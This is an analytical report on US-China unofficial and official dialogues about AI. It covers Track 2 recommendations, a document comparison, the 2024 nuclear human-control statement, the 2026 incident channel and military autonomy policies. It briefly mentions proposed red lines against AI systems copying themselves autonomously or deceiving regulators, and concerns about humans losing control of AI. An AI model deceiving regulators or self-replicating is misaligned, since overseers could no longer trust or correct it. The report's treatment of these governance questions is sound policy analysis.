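The Track 2 Dialogue on the Digital Economy brings together former officials, academics and people from industry. It held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025, with a Chinese team that included the executive secretary of the national semiconductor industry association. The talks were off the record, but the organisers published a "consensus agreement" that names Chinese delegates and makes recommendations to both governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025).

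The delegates recommended, among other things, that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and that leading AI companies and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue about humans losing control of AI. They also recommended that the two countries develop compatible methods of testing AI models, which they thought more realistic in the near term than a single standard. They noted that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the two sides can easily misunderstand which one is meant.

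The delegates also asked for looser export controls, a way for companies to get off control lists, and projects using Chinese batteries to power American data centres. Several delegates work in industries that would benefit, so their consensus partly reflects a shared commercial interest. The delegates listed biotechnology among the less sensitive fields for joint AI research, although the same document says Americans worry about AI and biological weapons.

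The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West, who sign public statements. Their Ditchley Statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a later statement from Beijing, which set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves autonomously or deceiving regulators. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. According to Guest and Williams, some people from companies signed the Beijing statement too.

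A signed statement puts the scientists' reputations behind a warning, and anyone can quote it. But if it sets a red line against deceiving regulators, someone still has to work out how regulators would detect the deception. The digital economy group gives officials a longer list of proposals that they can take up one at a time. Both kinds of document tell outsiders what the participants agreed on but not what they argued about. The separate glossaries from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue also show the disagreements.

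### Finding an agenda in published documents

Organisers can also look for common ground before anyone meets. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents on civilian AI, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

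The researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled any differences between their judgments by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, and "moderate" overlap meant partial agreement with important differences.

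| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; testing models, including by simulated attack |
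| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure rules; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The details are more useful to a negotiator than the grades. Both countries want companies to test their models, but they have tested for different things. A Chinese state-linked institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. In the American documents, the test was whether a model would make a chemical weapon easier to build than it already is with the internet. Officials who put "testing for chemical risks" on an agenda without knowing this could spend the first meeting talking about two different tests.

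Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from non-state actors. Treasury Secretary Bessent's plans for the official talks of November 2026 also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This overlap suggests that public documents can point to a workable agenda, though it does not show that the study influenced anyone, since the subject was obvious by then.

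The American half of the comparison quickly became outdated. Of its 189 passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded before the study appeared. Chinese texts changed too. One draft safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the mention.

Published texts can also understate what experts are willing to discuss. The researchers found much less about AI evading human control in the Chinese documents than in the American ones. Eighteen months after they collected the documents, Chinese delegates to the digital economy dialogue joined the Americans in recommending high-level talks on that subject. Chinese opinion may have shifted in the meantime, or the experts may already have been more worried than the documents suggested.

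The same method would work badly for military AI. A researcher could label passages in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but would have no similar published PLA policy to compare them with. China's position papers for the United Nations could substitute only if the researcher dropped the rule against texts written for foreigners. Readers could also easily mistake an empty column for disagreement, when the PLA might have a similar rule that it has not published.

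### What technical talks can give away

Even discussing safety techniques can spread the kind of knowledge that Guest and Williams warned about. Their example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, and so both safer and more useful, including for military purposes.

A delegate may also reveal how capable a country's AI systems are, either deliberately, to build trust, or by accident, for example when describing where a company spends its research money. A rival that learns its opponent is weaker than it feared may take greater risks. Such disclosures may also speed up an AI race, but Guest and Williams noted that formal models give conflicting results on this.

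American and Chinese organisers have reason to take the problem seriously, because the two countries' nuclear laboratories ran technical exchanges in the 1990s until the American side halted them in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying.

Guest and Williams advised organisers to choose subjects that participants can discuss without secret technical details. Delegates can compare their experience of regulation, outside audits and risk assessments, or debate which red lines governments should adopt. For technical sessions, Guest and Williams suggested safety methods that do little to make an AI system more powerful, such as detecting abnormal behaviour. They limited their advice to the agenda and set aside the risk that someone spies on the delegates.

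As a simpler safeguard, participants in the nuclear talks worked mostly from public documents. An American could explain the published Nuclear Posture Review at length without having to decide, sentence by sentence, what was secret. Chinese officers had fewer published texts to work from, which may be one reason they took so long to speak freely. The organisers also consulted US officials beforehand about the timing, the subjects and the messages Washington wanted to convey.

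### Whether civilian subjects are easier

Some evidence supports Xiao and Zhu's expectation that civilian AI would be easier to discuss than military AI. The digital economy group published joint recommendations, while the Brookings-Tsinghua teams have published separate definitions but no confidence-building measure for the two militaries. Civilian talks can also last for years. The Track 2 Economic Dialogue, which began in 2010, held its 30th round in April 2026, as the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance reported in *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026). And the official AI talks of 2026 began within the two countries' trade consultations.

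But recommending something is much easier than getting two armed forces to do it, so the published results exaggerate the difference. The two countries have also made progress on military subjects. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons almost two years before the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. When they reached that agreement in September 2026, the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Experts have also kept discussing military dangers, for instance at a December 2025 meeting in Beijing on nuclear deterrence and AI that the Hong Kong foundation CUSEF (2025) supported.

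Some civilian subjects are also among the most contentious, including economic policies such as tariffs and controls on advanced chips. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) warned that economic tensions often hold back nuclear talks.

The easier subjects seem to be the ones where neither country has to give up an advantage. Neither side loses much by keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and the same was probably true of the promise about nuclear weapons, since neither government had announced any wish to let a machine launch them. Chip controls are a civilian matter, but Washington uses them to stay ahead in AI, and it would have to give up some of that lead to satisfy Beijing.

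## What unofficial talks have passed on to governments

Supporters of Track 2 talks usually say the talks influence governments in steps. In this account, experts test an idea in private, and officials at home then take it up or disown it. If both governments like the idea, diplomats negotiate a text that the leaders announce as their own.

Outsiders can rarely see whether an idea passed from the experts to a government. A government that adopts an idea from experts has no reason to credit them, and it would make the same announcement if it had reached the idea alone. Dates are easier to check. If a government published an idea before the experts took it up, it did not get the idea from them, though they may still have helped persuade the other side to accept it.

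### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The best candidate for Track 2 influence is the statement on nuclear weapons from Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two presidents affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, but each government included the point in its own readout, along with a statement that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

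The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on the same principle, and had discussed nuclear scenarios from the beginning. But the American commitment has a long official history of its own:

- March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommends that Washington publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same promise from Russia and China.
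- July 2022: The United States, Britain and France promise to keep humans in control, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- October 2022: The Pentagon repeats the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review.
- November 2023: Biden and Xi meet in California and agree to hold official talks on AI, but make no nuclear pledge.
- May 2024: A State Department official publicly urges China and Russia to match the Western promise.
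- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm the principle in Lima.

Washington therefore did not need to get the idea from the dialogue, and may well have been the source of it there. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when it published the 2022 review, and he later led the American team in the dialogue.

China's agreement is harder to explain. Before the California meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons was coming, but the meeting produced none. Beijing accepted one a year later. During that year, the Track 2 teams met in Munich and Bali, and American officials were also asking China for this promise, so the timing does not show how much each influenced Beijing.

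Official diplomacy is the simpler explanation. Washington had already made the same promise and was asking for something specific that only Xi could grant. China also gave up little by making it. The experts may have helped by persuading Chinese officials that the request was not a trap. Chinese specialists have long suspected that American arms control proposals are meant to expose or limit China's smaller arsenal, and a former vice foreign minister such as Fu Ying could reassure colleagues in a way that an American diplomat could not. This is plausible, but confirming it would require an account of the decision from someone in the Chinese government.

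American openness probably helped too. Because the 2022 review was public, American officials could ask China to match a promise their own government had already made, and Chinese officials could read exactly what the promise covered.

The Lima wording is narrower than the American original. The Nuclear Posture Review keeps a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, while the two presidents mentioned only the decision. If an AI system in a warning centre wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president who believed the report ordered a launch, the launch would be consistent with the Lima statement because a human made the decision. Under the American review, a human would also have had to be involved in producing the warning. The Lima statement therefore does not clearly address the accident that Gregory Allen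 feared, a false alarm from a Chinese early-warning system.

### The PLA's refusals

Track 2 had less success with the PLA, which twice refused to discuss AI with the Pentagon. The refusals came between 2018, when the Pentagon created the centre where Allen worked, and 2022, when he disclosed them. Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary that the requests and refusals were unclassified but that the US government had never publicly acknowledged them.

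Talks had influential supporters in both countries. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, argued in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules, including on AI. Fu published similar appeals while leading the Chinese Track 2 team. In March 2021 the American commission recommended that the Pentagon discuss with the Chinese military how AI affects stability in a crisis.

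The refusals suggest a limit on what the experts can pass on. Fu's standing came from the Foreign Ministry and the legislature, neither of which decides what PLA officers discuss with foreigners. The retired officers on the Chinese team could explain the idea to former colleagues but could not approve it. However, the refusals are weaker evidence against Track 2 if they came early, since the dialogue began only in October 2019.

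### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one, which also included officials from several other agencies.

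The choice of delegation leaders matched what each government wanted to discuss. The Americans wanted to talk about the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. But the leaders were not well placed to address the other side's concerns, since a technology specialist cannot lift export controls and a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States may not be equipped to compare safety tests.

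The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks while Biden was in office. Little of the Brookings-Tsinghua teams' experience seems to have reached the officials who prepared for Geneva, and Ryan Hass of Brookings later harshly criticised the American preparation. Although the officials could not agree on an agenda, the leaders issued a single-sentence statement in Lima six months after Geneva.

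### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Official contact resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's readout of the summit explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When a reporter asked about AI talks a few days later, on 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

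The first exchange took place on 20 September in New York, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Commerce Ministry's announcement of 24 September, as Global Times reported it, gave no details of the discussions.

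Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a formal channel, including an emergency line. On 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm this, and Guo referred the reporter to earlier announcements and to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Two days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced the channel. The ministry listed it in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

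The incident channel went from an American proposal to two published texts in six days. Experts had been discussing similar measures for years. Hotlines and shared incident reports were among the ideas from the 2023 workshop that OpenAI helped to host, and Kahl had suggested a common classification of incidents. But nothing published connects Bessent's proposal to a particular dialogue, and the idea of a hotline could have come from the one that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The governments also left out the definitions, on which the experts had worked hardest. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident.

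Another possible explanation for the proposal is a reported false alarm. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a blog post republished by a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report of 18 September about the incident, which happened that spring. In this account, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot whose output wrongly indicated that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

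There is little evidence for the blogger's view that the report prompted the agreement. The blogger relied on timing, since the New York talks began two days after the report appeared. But the two presidents had agreed on AI talks in May, and neither government has linked the channel to the ship. The story is still a good test of what the channel is for. The Americans had caught the mistake before it harmed anyone, so they could reasonably have decided there was no incident to report. China would probably have wanted to know how close US forces came to boarding one of its ships because of a chatbot's error.

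### Two versions of one agreement

The article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the September announcements from both governments. The two announcements differ only slightly.

| Point | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
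| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from the name for the technology, the sentences match almost word for word. The governments evidently negotiated a common text, and each then put in its own term. The September agreement is better documented than most summit claims because each government has itself published the same promise.

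An official could still use the difference in names to avoid reporting an accident. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. If a fairly simple program caused the accident, the official could argue that the program was not "SI". This argument would be harder to make under the Chinese text.

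The governments disagree more seriously about what the dialogue should lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. The day Stan's article appeared, Guo told reporters in Beijing that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance and that China would also keep talking to the United States through the government dialogue, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Beijing thinks the bilateral talks can contribute to a worldwide system, while Washington accepts them only if they do not. These positions are compatible as long as officials discuss incidents and tests, but much less so if they start drafting rules that other countries might adopt.

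Foreign Minister Wang Yi summarized the summit slightly differently. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. This was close to the aim Bessent had described in May, keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Neither Wang's summary nor the two sentences about the dialogue and the channel mentioned military AI.

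ABC News reported that the summit produced a separate promise, announced by China's Foreign Ministry, to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces. It is unclear from the one-page Chinese statement, which ABC News described as light on details, whether a dangerous military accident involving AI would fall under the memorandum, the AI channel or both.

### What Xi agreed to in Shenzhen

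On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that their agreement on military AI was one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne quoted three versions of the agreement from the interview: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

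The three versions would be quite different rules. If an admiral ordered an attack on a fleet and released 200 drones that then chose their own targets, the attack would comply with the third version because a human launched the operation. The first version covers "any" military decision, so it would seem to require human involvement each time a drone picks a ship. The second depends on whether choosing one ship counts as a major action. A Treasury secretary speaking on television could easily have used three phrases for one idea, but a Pentagon lawyer would need to know which one the presidents had accepted.

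In the Chinese readout, Xi spoke only of human control over AI in general, which does not settle the matter. The version on China Military Online, the PLA's news site, has a separate paragraph on what the two sides agreed, which does not mention AI. They agreed that the meeting had been positive and constructive, and that they would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". The readout names four senior Chinese officials who attended, including Wang and He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads the trade talks, but no military officer.

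Wang had also used much the same language about human control before Xi did. On 23 October, he told two American visitors that China and the United States should ensure that AI develops under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). They were discussing AI governance in general, and if Wang could say this without making a promise about weapons, Xi's words in Shenzhen do not amount to one.

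By early December, no Chinese text appears to have confirmed Bessent's account. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Two precedents give reason not to dismiss Bessent's statement. In September he also announced an agreement before Beijing did, and China's Foreign Ministry avoided confirming the incident channel until it published the list of outcomes. That confirmation came within a week, however, and two weeks have now passed since Shenzhen. The delay was longer over Iran. In May the White House claimed an agreement that Chinese statements did not affirm, but in September both governments said Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Beijing may publish its version of the military agreement later, perhaps in the action plan.

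Until Beijing confirms it in its own words, the agreement is less useful than the Lima statement. If the PLA fielded a weapon that violated the agreement, American diplomats would have no Chinese text to quote, and Beijing could reply that Xi had spoken only about AI in general. A Chinese officer who wanted stricter rules could not cite the agreement to a superior. Track 2 experts would also have trouble building on it, because the Chinese participants would first have to accept an American account of what Xi had said.

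The United States also takes on some risk by being the only side to announce the promise. Journalists and allies can hold Washington, but not Beijing, to Bessent's words, even in their broadest form. American planners might also assume that Chinese forces now keep a human involved in every major attack. They would be relying on a promise whose wording they do not know, from a military that has published no rule for carrying it out.

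### The November exchange and the empty desk

It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay on what the dialogue should discuss next, with a caption that still described the exchange as set for that month. Neither government appears to have reported since then that it happened.

The officials may have met without announcing it, the date may have slipped, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit itself as the exchange. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reported that Bessent had said on 10 November that the summit would "advance" the new dialogue. This could mean that officials would hold a session there or that the presidents would encourage one. If the presidents' conversation was the exchange, it was a poor substitute for the comparison of testing methods that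 Bessent had promised. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would take specialists far longer than a summit allows.

In the 10 November speech, Bessent described the incident channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Huxiu post named Bessent as the American lead and found that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility. The blogger also expected the two sides to argue over who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

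These gaps matter most in the first hour of a crisis. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network at three in the morning, Washington time, someone at the American company would have to recognise what had happened and know which US official to call. That official would need the authority to admit to a foreign government that an American system was responsible. Someone in Beijing would then have to answer the call and warn the people who might otherwise prepare to retaliate. The two governments have published a promise to set up this arrangement, but no phone number, duty officer or list of reportable events. They may have settled some of these details privately. They would have good reason to keep a phone number secret, but less reason to withhold the name of the responsible agency.

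### The maritime precedent

The two militaries have had an arrangement for talking about accidents since January 1998, when US defense secretary William Cohen and Chinese defense minister Chi Haotian signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). It provides for regular meetings where officers discuss the safety of ships and aircraft operating near each other. It does not limit weapons or settle territorial claims.

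The agreement was of little use in its first crisis. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days until diplomats negotiated their release. But in September the two militaries held a special meeting under the agreement, in Guam, to discuss how to avoid another collision. In 2014 the two countries adopted rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and a year later they added rules for aircraft. Officers could review how well both sides were following the rules at the regular MMCA meetings.

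Beijing cancelled meetings between US and Chinese military officers in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the officers met again in Hawaii in April 2024.

Godek and Elmgren drew on this experience in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a 2026 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They concluded that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in taking part.

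China cancelled the MMCA meetings in 2022 to punish Washington over Taiwan, even though they were regular and narrow in scope and both navies presumably still wanted to avoid collisions. No design can protect a channel from a leader who decides to cancel it for that purpose. The advantage of a standing arrangement was clearer afterwards. Once the presidents had agreed to resume, the officers knew what the meeting was for and who should attend, and they held it within five months. The Geneva talks had left no such routine, and more than two years passed before the two governments held another formal exchange on AI.

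Godek and Elmgren want to give AI the same kind of routine. Their standing dialogue would have a coordinating group led by appointed representatives, with specialised subgroups under it, and the two governments would introduce it in phases. It would do four jobs:

- develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- exchange information regularly about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
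- set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident;
- consult after an incident and review what went wrong.

The first and third jobs would fill the gaps in the September agreement. Track 2 experts have the most to pass on to governments for the first, since they have spent years comparing definitions and ways of classifying AI risks. The fourth, which the MMCA provided after the collision near Hainan, may be the most realistic thing to expect from an AI channel. A government may not trust a warning from its rival during a crisis, but the two sides can still meet months later to work out how to prevent another one.

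The proposal would also make the channel less dependent on trade. The AI talks are currently part of consultations that mainly concern tariffs. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, ABC News reported, and they will probably make the next decision on it when they meet in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop too. The link may also have protected the talks so far, because both governments badly want the trade consultations to continue. The Huxiu post noted that American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on 8 September, and the Chinese delegation still came to New York 12 days later. A separate AI dialogue would be safer from a tariff dispute, but Beijing could also cancel it with less risk to the trade consultations.

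For military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships, Godek and Elmgren recommended adapting the two defence ministries' existing channels, including the MMCA and their telephone line. This would involve the officers who would have to carry out whatever Xi agreed to in Shenzhen. The PLA would also have to put AI on the agenda of a meeting with the Pentagon, which it twice refused to do.

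## What each country has published on military and civilian AI

Washington publishes rules for its own armed forces' use of AI, and Beijing mostly does not. The Trump administration replaced or reopened much of the American military material in 2026. Chinese diplomats have published several papers on military AI, and Beijing has more binding rules for civilian AI than Washington does.

### The American military documents

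| Document | Issued by | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles (February 2020) | Secretary of defense | The Defense Department | In force as part of Directive 3000.09 |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised January 2023) | Deputy secretary of defense | The Defense Department | The 2023 text is the latest known public version; a rewrite was due in September |
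| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | State Department | Nobody in law; states that endorse it make a political promise | Apparently never withdrawn |
| National security memorandum and AI framework (October 2024) | The Biden White House | The military, intelligence and other security agencies | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Military AI strategy (January 2026) | Secretary of defense | The Defense Department | In force |
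| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11 (June 2026) | President Trump | The military, intelligence and other security agencies | In force |

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of these policies on weapons. The Pentagon cleared both the original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), for public release. In 2012, no other country had published such a detailed policy, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart, a working group and some clarifications but no major new limits.

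Suppose a company proposes a drone that patrols a coast, looks for air-defence radars and attacks any it finds without human approval. Under the directive, the drone is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets by itself. Three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

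The drone must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts to defeat it. It must stay within the area and time the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. If engineers later retrain it to hunt trucks, it would probably need both rounds of approval again because the kind of target is new.

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which a human chooses the targets;
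- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people;
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- non-lethal weapons that use no physical force, such as jammers, against objects.

Human Rights Watch pointed out that senior officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A war over Taiwan would meet that condition, so the review might not apply in the conflict that most worries Chinese planners.

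Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and all cyber capabilities, so it would not apply if the Pentagon deliberately sent an AI agent into a Chinese power company's network.

The directive also offers little guidance on software that recommends targets to a human. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Under the usual reading of the directive, Claude was not an autonomous weapon if an officer approved each target, however little time the officer had to think. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued that this reading is too narrow. The directive's definition depends on who selects the target, so they want the Pentagon to apply it to any software that selects targets for other weapons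 to hit.

The directive does not precisely define its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 revision kept "judgment" but deleted several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word "control" had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that, under the directive, there "has always been" a human in the loop when the military uses autonomous systems, but the directive contains no such rule. The senior review exists because the Pentagon may want weapons that choose targets without an operator. Anyone can check the official's claim against the published directive, but they cannot do the same when a Chinese spokesman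 describes the PLA's internal rules.

Outsiders, including Chinese analysts, can find out which officials must approve certain autonomous weapons, but not how the Pentagon applies the procedure or whether those officials have ever turned a weapon down. In 2019 a spokesman reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Officials later declined repeatedly to say whether that had changed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

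### What the Trump administration changed

The 2020 ethical principles cover all of the department's AI, including the targeting software that is exempt from the senior review. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", for example, means the military can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles set goals for designers and commanders but do not name anyone who must approve a particular system.

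The State Department launched the Political Declaration, which contains similar ideas, in The Hague in February 2023 and asked other governments to endorse it. It calls for legal reviews, testing and senior oversight of the most consequential uses. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. The first version included human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the State Department removed this before opening the text for endorsement that November. American diplomats therefore had less to cite in the declaration than in the Nuclear Posture Review during the year before the Lima meeting.

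The October 2024 framework was stricter than Directive 3000.09 in some ways. It covered the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, which is outside the directive and has taken part in American drone strikes. It also barred all agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required testing and a risk assessment for other sensitive uses.

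In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden memorandum behind this framework and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. This withdrew a published US rule on nuclear weapons that was broader than the sentence Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the same promise, but it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by it.

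NSPM-11 tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to choose systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter a system the military depends on. The memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but its public text has no rule on nuclear weapons. A classified annex was to follow within 90 days. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex.

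Trump also ordered standard methods for testing security agencies' AI and a new policy on how the agencies govern it. The order calls for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate", so some of what replaces the 2024 framework may never become public.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. Previously, a directive could remain in effect for up to ten years. The deadline fell on 3 September, and that week the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still discussed what the update should contain. No new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the text without releasing it. American experts who explain the 2023 version to Chinese colleagues should warn them that it may be out of date.

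In the January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. Once suppliers can no longer impose their own limits, the remaining limits come from the law and the Pentagon's policies, so the directive the Pentagon is rewriting matters more.

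Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. It would spell out what human judgment involves, such as a way for the operator to intervene and a record of how the system chose its targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version was much less specific, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

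### China's papers for other governments

China's documents on military AI mostly come from diplomats and set out what all countries should do. The earliest is a position paper for a December 2016 conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. In it, China supported a binding agreement on the use of such weapons, modelled on the ban on blinding lasers.

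The ban that Chinese diplomats proposed in April 2018, on use but not development, covered only "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, set out the five features by which China defined them:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
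- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, China's proposed ban covers almost nothing that a military would want. It would not cover the radar-hunting drone if the operator could call it back, or if the drone learned nothing new in flight. The United States would require two rounds of senior approval for this drone, while China could use it freely and still support the ban. Kania doubted that any military was interested in a weapon it could not stop, and thought the definition let China appear to support a ban while continuing to develop autonomous weapons.

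A more charitable explanation is that China started with the weapons that everyone could agree to ban, as diplomats often do. A later Chinese paper, from 2022, proposed regulating the rest, but it did not include the regulations that China applies to itself.

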